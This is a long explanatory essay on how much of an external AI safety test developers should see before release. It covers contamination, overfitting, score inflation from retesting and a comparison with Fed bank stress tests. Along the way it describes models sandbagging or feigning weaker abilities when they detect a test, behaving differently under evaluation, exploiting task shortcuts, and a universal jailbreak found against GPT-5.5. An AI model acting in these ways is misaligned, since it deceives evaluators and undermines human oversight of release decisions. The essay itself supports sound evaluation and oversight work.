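# Should AI developers get private access to external safety tests before release?

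## What it means for a developer to see a safety test

Companies that train advanced AI models (developers) often let outside organisations, public or private (evaluators), test a new model before its release. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, weak protection against misuse and bad behaviour by the model itself. The developer can use the findings when deciding whether to release the model and with what precautions. Before testing starts, the two have to agree on how much of the test the developer may see and whether it may use the test while working on its model.

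Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 scenarios. In 400, the model gets a hacking or biology task. In another 300, someone tries to trick it into helping a criminal, and in the last 300 it gets routine office work and an opportunity to cheat. A month before release, the developer asks for all 1,000. Its safety team has a good reason to want them, which is to find problems while there is still time to fix them. But if the team fixes the model on these scenarios and the evaluator then scores it on the same ones, a safer model and a model that has only learned the scenarios may get the same mark. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key beforehand.

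### Who does the testing, and for what

Some evaluators are government bodies. Ten governments and blocs, including the UK, the US, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which publishes shared guidance such as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Others are non-profits, such as METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of virology. Others are companies whose business is testing, such as Haize Labs. Leonard Tang, who co-founded it, told Sherwood News that it was started partly because nobody could take the big labs at face value when they called their own model the safest.

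Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* divides what evaluators test into capabilities, alignment and safeguards.

Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous if someone wanted it to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives priority to chemical and biological misuse, hacking, and the ability to carry out long chains of actions unsupervised. In one common format, evaluators hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system and score the model on whether it finds it. Each such task, together with its scoring rule, is an item. Evaluators must also draw out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. If they do too little of it, they will underestimate what a determined criminal could get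 the model to do. They also ask for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability.

In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to draw out a dangerous ability the model may have, despite developer protections such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers. Propensity evaluations test the model's own tendencies by measuring how often it deceives its user, cheats on a task or works around human oversight when nobody has asked it to.

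It matters which way the developer would like each score to move. On safeguards and tendencies it wants the model to resist more attacks and misbehave less, and so does everyone else. The only doubt is whether the improvement is real. Capability tests are more awkward. A high score on the 400 hacking and biology tasks could oblige the developer to add protections or postpone the release, so the low score is the convenient one. (A developer that sells its model to security teams may be proud of a high hacking score, so the direction is worth checking case by case.)

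A developer that has the test items can lower a capability score in two ways. It can remove the dangerous ability, for instance by leaving certain material out of training, or it can train the model to fail those particular tasks, which the AI Security Institute already lists among its concerns. A model might even fail them deliberately without any prompting from its developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines sandbagging as a model intentionally underperforming, or hiding what it can do, when it detects a test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that a model could pretend to lack an ability when audited and then show it once in use.

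### Access to the test and access to the model

In writing on AI testing, "access" nearly always means the evaluator's access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into how much of the model the evaluator can reach, how much the developer tells the evaluator, and how long the evaluator has. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system and allows further training. The time available before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, an evaluator best known for its work on deceptive models, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

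According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and rarely more than a few weeks before launch. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research calls for evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI has since announced that staff from four organisations will become "embedded assessors", but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the terms fell far short of what the company had promised.

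The evaluator's access to the model doesn't determine the developer's access to the test. An evaluator could have a complete copy of the model and show the developer none of the test, or it could send the developer every scenario and get only four days with a chat window in return. The developer who wants 1,000 scenarios a month ahead is asking for more time with the test than many evaluators get with the model. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator does not get the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the developer does not see the test items.

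Developers' access to tests and evaluators' access to models get tied together in negotiations. Pre-release testing depends largely on companies' goodwill, and an interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator who refuses to hand over the scenarios may well wonder whether they will be invited back.

### Six levels of access to the test

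Between showing the developer nothing and giving it everything there are several intermediate steps. It helps to separate the test design (what the test is meant to measure, how the evaluator built it and why anyone should believe the scores) from the test content, meaning the items, answers and scoring materials themselves. From least to most, the evaluator can give the developer:

1. The published design only. The developer can criticise the method and build a similar test of its own, but it cannot check a single item. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends roughly this for public reporting on tests too dangerous to publish: a description of how the evaluator made and validated the items, perhaps with some invented examples.

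2. The total score. The developer hears that its model resisted 212 of the 300 attempts to misuse it. It knows it has a problem but not where. It can change the model and ask for another run, however. Each scored run of one model version that teaches the developer something about the result is an attempt, and a long series of attempts gives away a little about the test each time. NIST, the US standards agency, works at this level in its AITE programme, which runs models on data their developers have not seen and publishes the scores with their margins of error.

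3. Results item by item. Now the developer can see that, say, 60 of the 88 failures came from requests disguised as fiction, and put its effort there. How much this reveals depends on what comes with each result. A bare list of passes and fails under code numbers gives away little, while a full transcript contains the item.

4. A practice set. The evaluator hands over 200 of the 1,000 scenarios for the developer to use as it likes, and keeps the other 800 for the result that counts. The developer can debug its setup, try out repairs and rerun the 200 every day. The evaluator has several ways to draw the line between the two parts.

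5. All the items, for private runs only. The developer can spot broken items, measure every draft of its model and see exactly what the final test will contain. It promises not to train on any of it. Even if it keeps that promise to the letter, it can run ten drafts and release the one with the best score, which fits the model to the test without any training on the items.

6. All the items, with permission to train on them. The scenarios become teaching material. The model may well improve as a result, but the evaluator needs new items to find out.

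It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has only run a test privately or has also trained on it. Staff who have read the scenarios can write similar ones, or have a model write thousands, and train on those without copying a line. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada raises this concern in its guidance and concludes that only holding back a large share of the items reduces the risk by much. It also says in the same guidance that developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make their models safer. Both points seem right, but they conflict over how much developers should see.

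An evaluator can also reveal its tests unintentionally. If it tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer receives every prompt, and its logs may contain a test set that the evaluator never chose to share. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and OpenAI reports giving evaluators "zero-data retention where needed".

### How a score can mislead

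Overfitting is improvement on particular items that does not carry over to new items of the same kind. Suppose the practice set includes 60 of the 300 misuse attempts, and the evaluator keeps the other 240 as a held-out set, which the developer does not see before the result counts. After training, the model resists 59 of the 60 practice attempts but only half of the held-out ones, so the practice result alone would have made the training look more successful than it was.

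Evaluators can overfit as well. If they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later report results on, they will overstate what the model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks this among the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation, and tells evaluators to tune their prompts on separate items.

Teaching to the test is a different fault, and a held-out set may miss it entirely. The developer trains the model for the kinds of cases in the test instead of the broader quality the test is meant to measure. If all 300 misuse attempts are in English, the developer can train its model to resist attacks in English and neglect those in Swahili. The model then does well on the held-out 240 too, because they are also in English. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly says it is hard to tell whether training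 has simply taught models to game companies' own alignment benchmarks.

Contamination means that test items, their answers or close variants are in the training data or within the model's reach during the test. For example, a forum post containing a biology item and its answer might end up in the next model's training data, or an evaluator might leave a solution file in the folder where the model is working. This can happen by accident, and even when the developer has officially seen nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the word only for training data, but a score is equally worthless if the model finds the answer during the test.

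Angulo and colleagues define contamination even more broadly. They list five ways it can happen, and keeping the test set private prevents only one, the leak of the items themselves. A model may have read the published case reports that an evaluator used to write a private genomics test. Its training data may come from after the discovery it has to predict. It may have seen so many problems built on the same template that a new one takes no real reasoning, or it may find the answer during the test run.

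Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. For example, a model given the accounts of a company with an obviously invented name might note in its reasoning that this looks like a test, and take none of the money. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two such changes, in which the model either does badly on purpose or presents itself as safer and more cooperative than it is. Evaluators can look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but finding none proves little, because a model may recognize a test without writing about it.

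If a developer with access to the test trains on its 300 office scenarios, it could unintentionally teach its model to recognize a test of honesty. The model might then behave honestly only in scenarios written in that style, including any held-out ones by the same writers.

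## Deciding what the result is for and what sharing would gain

These distortions from a developer's early access do far more harm to some uses of the score than to others. The same 1,000 scenarios could help people find faults to repair, compare the model with its competitors, or decide whether to release it.

### Finding faults, comparing models and deciding on release

The decision is easiest when the test is meant to find faults. Suppose an evaluator gets the model to plan a hack of a hospital's computers by presenting the request as a film script. The attack works whether or not the developer had read the test beforehand, and the developer's safety team should be told about it in as much detail as possible.

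A decision to release the model rests mainly on what the evaluator did not find. If the model resists all 300 misuse attempts and the developer had seen none of them, the evaluator can treat the 300 as a random sample of such attacks. A model that failed against 1% of these attacks would have only about a 5% chance of resisting 300 in a row (0.99 to the power of 300), so the true rate is probably below 1%. If the developer trained on the 300, this calculation no longer applies, because the model may resist those attacks and still fail against most others. Early access let the developer fix the model, but the evaluator can no longer use the test to check whether the fixes worked.

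When a developer has seen a test in advance, bad results are more trustworthy than good ones. If a model still gives way to 88 of the 300 scenarios after its developer had them all a month ahead, the developer clearly has a problem. In capability tests the reassuring result is a low score, so early access makes low scores less trustworthy. A high score could come from memorised answers, but a false alarm is less dangerous than false reassurance. An evaluator that has shared its test can therefore still use the results to argue for more precautions, but can hardly use them to argue that the model is safe.

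A comparison is only fair if every model faces the same conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all models. It cites METR, which ran the models again after enlarging its task suite and moving it to new software. Developers' own figures often don't meet this standard. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI long reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic at one point used 489. Giving one developer early access is more unfair, because nobody can see it in the figures. Giving every developer the same access doesn't help much, because one company might train on the items while another only reads them, and the ranking would then partly reflect which company had fewer scruples.

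The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, describes three reasons for bringing in outsiders: to check the developer's own tests, to examine the model by independent methods, and to supply expertise or people the developer lacks. Evaluators brought in for the third reason are effectively extra staff. A biosecurity firm that builds a test for the developer's internal use can share everything about it with the developer, but it shouldn't later present the same test as an independent check.

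The model being tested may also behave differently depending on how the result will be used. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores seemed likely to block its release or lead the company to remove the tested ability. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, which makes the correct answers less reassuring.

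### What sharing would gain, and whether it takes the exact items

The main argument for sharing is that the developer can fix the model before release. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, with work that led to "concrete improvements in our systems", including work on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI doesn't say what the improvements were or whether it made them before release, so this is only one developer's claim that outside findings helped.

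The UK institute's hacking tests of GPT-5.5 show what such a finding contains. OpenAI supplied a list of malicious requests, and the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to comply across the whole list, even in long, multi-step tasks. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that inserted the pattern and kept it in place from one step to the next. To fix a weakness like this, a developer needs the pattern and a few transcripts. It gains little from seeing a secret list of requests, and in this case OpenAI had supplied the list itself.

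The strongest objection to sharing the failed scenarios is that a developer given 88 of them may patch only those 88. The Frontier Model Forum says that training often changes a model's behaviour only superficially, and that safeguards which stop a direct request can fail against an indirect one. If the evaluator instead describes the weakness ("the filter checks each message but not the conversation as a whole"), the developer has to deal with the cause, and the evaluator can still use its scenarios to check the repair.

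Developers can also find mistakes in the test. OpenAI lists faults such as wrong answer keys, missing files, unreliable services and scoring that depends on details missing from the task description, and considers them common enough to treat as a standard risk. It found significant problems in SWE-bench Verified, whose items are public, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability meaningfully.

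A developer has little reason to report errors that work in its favour. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts. A developer worried about a high capability score would gladly point out such errors, but it would be less eager to mention a task with a missing file, which no model can solve and which keeps the score low. Evaluators can catch many errors by reading transcripts themselves, and a practice set will expose any fault that runs through the whole test, such as a scoring rule that is too strict about formatting. To spot one-off errors, the developer does need to see the item concerned, but the evaluator can share it after recording the score.

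Developers also know things that outsiders don't about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. GPT-5.5 does better at long hacking tasks if the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work) condenses earlier steps so that the model doesn't lose them. An evaluator who left this out would underestimate the model. Results also depend on how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) a model may use. When the UK institute raised the limit in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks those who test capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex.

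The developer can do all of that without seeing any test items. With a practice set, its engineers could also find out why the model keeps failing halfway through a task. But a developer that would prefer a low hacking score has little incentive to help raise it. If it had the exact tasks, it could even recommend settings that make the model do badly on them. Evaluators should therefore try their own settings as well as the developer's.

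Reproducing a result, by contrast, does require the exact items. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a rerun needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum says reruns often reveal programming errors, biased scoring, or results that depend on the wording of a prompt, though it cites no particular cases. It is describing outsiders who rerun a developer's tests, but a developer that doubts an evaluator's result would need the same things. The developer wouldn't need the items before the test, though, and it wouldn't need all of them, since the Forum says most reruns focus on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. The evaluator could release 20 disputed items after scoring and never use them again, or ask another evaluator to do the rerun and release none.

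A developer may train many versions of a model before release, while the evaluator often sees only the last one, for a few days. If the developer could run the test itself, it might notice in which week a dangerous ability appeared or a safeguard weakened. Staff at the US Federal Reserve made a similar case for showing banks how the Fed's stress test works: a bank could then work out how a change in its business would affect its result. However, a developer that tests every version can also pick the one that happens to score best. It can follow trends without the real test items, by using a practice set or building its own test from the published design.

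Private sharing also gives evaluators an alternative to publication when test items are hazardous. A developer's biologists can check a pathogen question that nobody should put online. The list of malicious requests for GPT-5.5 was similarly hazardous, although in that case the developer shared it with the evaluator. However, every extra copy has to be guarded, and the evaluator may have no right to share tests that touch on classified subjects. The developer usually needs only a description of the failures, such as that the model corrected mistakes in a laboratory procedure it should have refused to discuss.

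### How US banks got to see their test

US banks had the same argument with their regulator and won it in 2026. Since 2009 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, has tested whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. It describes an imaginary recession using 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, then runs each bank's holdings through its own models to estimate how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) the bank would have left. Since 2020 the result has also helped determine how much capital a bank must hold. The recession scenarios correspond to the items of an AI test, and the models to its scoring rule. Even before they won, banks saw the scenarios ahead of each test, but they didn't see the full models.

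In the Federal Register (2019), the Fed explained why it would not publish the full details of its stress-test models. Banks could use the details to improve their results "without actually changing the risks they face". They might all buy the assets that the models favoured, or copy the models and stop working out their risks for themselves. Some people who wanted more detail asked the Fed to give it only to banks. The Fed also refused this, because its practice was to tell banks nothing about the test that it hadn't told the public.

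It instead published a compromise: fuller descriptions of its models, estimated losses for various groups of loans, and portfolios of invented loans with the losses its models projected for them. A bank could try its own methods on the invented loans and compare its results with the published projections. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be a practice set with the marks included.

In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and four other business groups sued the Fed. They argued that because the test results bind the banks, the Fed was making law in secret. They said capital requirements could move by billions of dollars from one year to the next for no evident reason, so banks held extra capital against surprises and had less to lend. In response to the charge that banks would game the models, the groups said that the Fed's supervisors could deal with it and that conforming to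 a legal standard is a good thing. They added that if a bank can improve its result without reducing its risk, the model has a weakness that outside experts could help to fix.

That last answer is a good reason to publish a scoring rule. If an AI evaluator counts every reply containing "sorry" as a refusal and publishes that rule, someone will soon point out the mistake. It is a poor reason to hand over test items, because the weakness of a set of 300 misuse attempts is its small size, which outside comment can't change. The legal argument also applies only in part, because AI developers still submit to most pre-release testing voluntarily. It would be stronger if a government made release depend on a score.

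The two sides paused the lawsuit in May 2025, according to Central Banking's *Fed agrees to unveil stress test models in transparency U-turn*, and in October the Fed disclosed the models, including their equations and coefficients. A staff memo, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, gave the reasons. The staff expected more public confidence, better models from outside comment, fewer surprises for banks, and better-informed investors. They conceded that banks might imitate the Fed's models, and that seeking comment before each important change could cause delays while risks built up wherever the test was lenient.

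Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the disclosure proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and make their balance sheets look better for the test. He also expected banks to object to whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about whatever made the test too easy, so the test would only get easier. AI evaluators should expect the same from developers who review their test items. The Fed also could not make the details secret again if disclosure turned out badly.

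Neither side had much evidence. Barr complained that the Fed admitted gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. Opponents of disclosure often cite an earlier test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies whose regulator had disclosed the test in full. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, write that it "failed spectacularly", and one commenter told the Fed, before it settled on its 2019 compromise, that disclosure had made the test useless. But a working paper on the same test, *The failure of supervisory stress testing*, gives two other causes: the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Disclosure may have made updating harder, which is another of Barr's fears for the Fed's test, but the case does not prove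 that the mortgage companies gamed theirs.

The first year under the new approach didn't settle the matter either. The Federal Reserve received five comments on its 2026 scenarios and changed them only slightly. It also froze capital requirements until 2027 to give itself time to consider separate comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called the freeze the stagnation he had warned about.

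Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks' capital fell by less in June's test than in any since 2020. Disclosure may not be the reason, because banks had less to gain from gaming the test while requirements were frozen, and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as one of the milder ones.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted its stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The Fed will invite comment every year on the scenarios and on important model changes, and will set banks' requirements using the average of two years' results. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects yearly swings in requirements to fall by about half. It will take some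 years to learn whether the reforms have made banks safer or only better at the test.

AI evaluators could borrow one detail of the timetable. Aiken and colleagues proposed testing each bank's holdings as they stood on 30 September and publishing the scenarios around 15 October. They wanted to allow time for public comment, but the order of the dates also stops a bank from rearranging those holdings after it reads that year's scenarios. A developer could likewise hand over the final version of its AI model before it sees any test items. The banks still know the models used in the stress test all year and can prepare for those.

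Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions. Banks would then have much less reason to game the test, and the Fed would have less reason to keep it secret. AI evaluators can serve both purposes by writing one set of test items to guide repairs and another to inform the decision on release.

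### Four positions on access

The banks' associations wanted the Fed to publish everything, and it now nearly does. In AI, the makers of public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified do the same. Anyone can then check the test, and no company has a private advantage. But published items end up in training data, so OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. Hazardous items can't be published at all. Publication makes the most sense for the test design and for scoring rules that don't reveal answers.

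Sharing everything privately with developers avoids the public leak and lets them fix faults fastest. The people who asked the Fed for a banks-only disclosure wanted this, as does any developer that asks for all 1,000 scenarios a month ahead. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada partly supports this when it says that developers may need detailed findings. The Fed refused because outsiders can't judge a result if they don't know what the company knew beforehand. That reason applies to AI tests too, though it hardly matters for a test meant only to find faults.

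NIST's AITE programme shares nothing before the result, and the UK institute also limits what developers see by asking them not to log its tests. Sharing nothing gives the score least affected by advance knowledge of the test, but the developer hears about faults late, and a broken test harness can go unnoticed until the end. The banks' complaint about fairness also partly applies, because a developer ought to know what standard it has to meet. The evaluator can address that complaint by publishing the test's design.

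The Fed took the remaining position in 2019, when it offered a practice set and withheld the other items. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada comes close by insisting that evaluators hold back a large share of their items. The evaluator has to write more items, and the developer may learn the style of the withheld items from the practice set. This is still the best of the four positions for a release decision, because the developer can debug its setup and try out fixes in advance. It needs the withheld items only to reproduce a result and track down one-off errors, and both can wait until the score is final.

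## How repeated testing inflates a score and how many attempts to allow

Even if the evaluator keeps the test items hidden, a developer can inflate its score by taking the test several times, without training on anything. Every score depends partly on luck, so the developer can report the highest one or, worse, use the scores to work out what earns a high score.

### Picking the best of several versions

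A model that would refuse 90% of all possible harmful requests might refuse 352, 360 or 369 of the 400 in a safeguard test, depending on which requests the evaluator happened to write.

A short calculation gives the usual size of this error. Count 1 for each refusal and 0 for each failure. If the true pass rate is p, the score on a single item has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent items add up, so the total over n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n turns it into a pass rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

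standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 400, it is 1.5 percentage points, or six requests.

Now suppose the developer has 27 versions of the model, all equally good, and reports only the best score. Write σ for the standard error, k for the number of versions and M for the error in the best score. If the errors are roughly normal, then for any positive number t the average of e^(t × error) is e^(t²σ²/2) for each version. The value of e^(tM) can't exceed the sum of these terms over all k versions, so its average is at most k × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms (and using the fact that the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials) gives

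average of M ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/σ, which gives

average of M ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

For 27 versions, √(2 ln 27) is about 2.6, so the average gain is at most 3.9 points. The actual average gain is about 3 points, because the best of 27 independent normal draws lies on average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests will therefore appear, on average, to refuse about 93%. Ten times as many versions would raise the gain only to a little over 4 points.

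*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this inflation the winner's curse. Companies have benefited from it on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, by testing versions privately and publishing the best. In a capability test, a low score helps the developer. If 27 versions can each really solve half of 400 hacking tasks, the lowest-scoring version will solve about 45% of them in the test.

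The figure of 3 points assumes that the versions' errors are independent, which they rarely are. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same requests, so if the evaluator happened to write easy ones, all 27 benefit and none gains on the others. If the errors have a correlation of r, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). At r = 0.9, the 3 points become about 1. (The ceiling of 3.9 holds whatever the correlation.)

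Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect on 36,000 image and language models. In each run they trained 30 versions with randomly chosen settings, then compared the version that did best on the test with the one that did best on separate data. Choosing by test result raised the score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and by 1 to 1.6 points on a much smaller test of recognising paraphrases. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods chose the same version. The gains were small partly because one version was often truly better than the rest.

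An evaluator that has to help choose a version can still score it fairly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* recommends splitting the test items into two parts, using one to choose the best version and the other to score it, then repeating this over many splits and averaging the scores. The evaluator has to run this procedure itself, because a developer who sees the results of every split could use them to choose another version.

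### Why reacting to scores does more damage

So far, all 27 versions existed before the first score came back. In that case, the margin of error grows slowly with the number of versions, roughly in proportion to √(log k / n) for k versions and n test items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard formula: the chance that at least one of k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). For 400 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.8 points for one version, 9.3 for 27 and 11.5 for 1,000. These margins are wide because the formula covers every possible pass rate.

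If the developer sees each score before it builds the next version, the formula no longer applies, and the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that uses nothing but total scores. Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no questions, and the attacker has never seen any of them:

1. The attacker submits 100 lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take 2.5 points.
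2. It throws away every list that scored below 50%. The remaining lists score about 52% on average.
3. For each question, it submits the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

Each remaining list is right slightly more often than wrong on these particular questions, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The final list should score about 61%, while the best of the 100 random lists would score about 56%. With 400 lists, the vote reaches about 71%, but the best single list gets only 57%. On new questions, all these lists score 50%.

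A developer submits a model rather than a list of answers, but can still inflate its score in much the same way. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes an attack that combines two existing language models. Each submission uses a different random rule to choose which model answers each prompt, and the final system follows the majority of the rules that scored well. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't prevent this attack, because a rule can be a formula that the system applies to whatever text it receives.

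Allouah and Duchi also found that the attack works better when the evaluator reports results by category. On four benchmarks, the attacker's final system came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 88% to 100% of trials when the evaluator reported results by category, and in 1% to 76% when it reported only totals. An evaluator that gives separate scores for hacking, biology and fraud may not realise how much information it is giving the developer.

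These attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any developer will get before a release. But an engineer can do a milder version of the same thing in good faith. Suppose they try 20 small changes, keep the eight that seemed to help, and combine them. Some of the eight seemed to help only by luck, and those lucky gains add up in the combined model's score, whereas picking the best of 20 versions inflates the score by only one version's luck.

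Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated how reusing a test set inflates a score, using pure noise, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 random measurements for each of 20,000 imaginary cases, gave every case a random label, and split the cases into a training set and a held-out set. Their simulated analyst kept 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them. The result scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no method can do better than 50% on new cases with random labels. The analyst had used the held-out set only to check the measurements, which many people would consider good practice.

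### Two algorithms that limit what a score reveals

How much repeated testing can inflate a score depends on how many different sequences of results the developer could have received. If an evaluator reports exact scores on 400 items, each report can take 401 values. By the fifth attempt, the four earlier reports could have formed about 26 billion different sequences, each of which could lead to a different model. A guarantee that covers all of them can only place the measured score within 19 points of the true one. This is a worst case, and the majority-vote attack would gain only a few points in five attempts. Both of the following methods therefore limit inflation by telling the developer less.

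Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gives the developer a new score only when a version clearly beats the previous best:

1. The evaluator chooses a step, for example 3 points, and starts with no record.
2. It scores each new version on the held-out set and keeps the score to itself.
3. If the score beats the record by more than the step, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step, tells the developer, and makes it the new record.
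4. Otherwise it repeats the old record.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the reported record stays within an error proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true quality of the best version so far, where k is the number of attempts and n is the number of test items. This holds even if the developer is trying to cheat. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, even thousands of attempts raise this limit only slightly. However, the test must be large for the guarantee to be useful. With 400 items and 27 attempts, the full formula guarantees only that the record is within about 43 points of the true quality, whatever the step.

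The Ladder does much better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt also describe a variant that sets its own step, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new version's score and the old one's. (If the two versions differ on 20 of 400 items, the step is about 1.1 points.) When they ran the majority-vote attack on a test with 4,000 hidden answers, the score from this variant rose only slightly, whereas exact scores soon became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the organisers' own method.

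The drawback of this protection is that the developer isn't told when a change makes the model worse. If a change weakens a safeguard so that the model refuses 70% of harmful requests instead of 90%, the Ladder reports the old record again, as it would if nothing had changed. This is acceptable in a competition, where only the best entry matters, but risky when a company is about to release the weakened version. The evaluator has to make sure that the company releases the version that set the record.

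A tester can reveal even less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a Ladder that reports only "improved" or "not improved" and stops after a fixed number of attempts or improvements. With 5,000 items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the margin of error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The same formula gives about 10 points for 400 items, ten attempts and three improvements. On eight datasets, AI research agents that developed models with this feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Withholding scores may therefore hinder developers less than they expect, at least when they have plenty of other data to learn from.

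Thresholdout, the method that Dwork and colleagues call a reusable holdout, suits an evaluator that has given the developer a practice set:

1. The evaluator sets a threshold, for example 4 points, and a budget for overfitting, for example three. It adds a little random noise to the threshold.
2. For each new version, it compares the score on the practice set with the score on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold (with fresh noise added for each comparison), it reports the practice score.
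4. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out score with some noise added, reduces the budget by one and adds new noise to the threshold.
5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a model scores 96% on the practice set and 94% on the held-out set. The developer gets back 96%, which it already knew, and learns only that its practice score is about right. If the scores are 99% and 80%, it gets back a figure such as 81% and uses up one of its three warnings. The developer therefore learns when a repair works only on the practice items, which it would not learn from the Ladder. It can also see from its own practice scores when a version has become worse. It doesn't learn its exact held-out score or which held-out items the model failed.

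Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough held-out items, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the truth until the budget for overfitting runs out. The number of items required grows with that budget and with ln(m)/τ², where m is the number of attempts. If few attempts overfit, the number of attempts can be exponential in the number of items. But the constants in the published formulas are so large that 27 attempts, with a budget of one and an error of at most 10 points, would require more than a million held-out items.

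Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use. Their noise experiment used 10,000 held-out cases and much looser settings, and the method still stopped the overfitting. No safety evaluator has a million items, so in practice both methods are sensible precautions but come without guarantees. Thresholdout seems better for safety work because developers need to know about bad results.

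### Reuse has done less harm than people feared

By this reasoning, popular public tests should have become worthless long ago. Researchers have tuned image models against the same test photographs for years, and contestants on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, submit thousands of entries. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that Kaggle results often showed significant overfitting.

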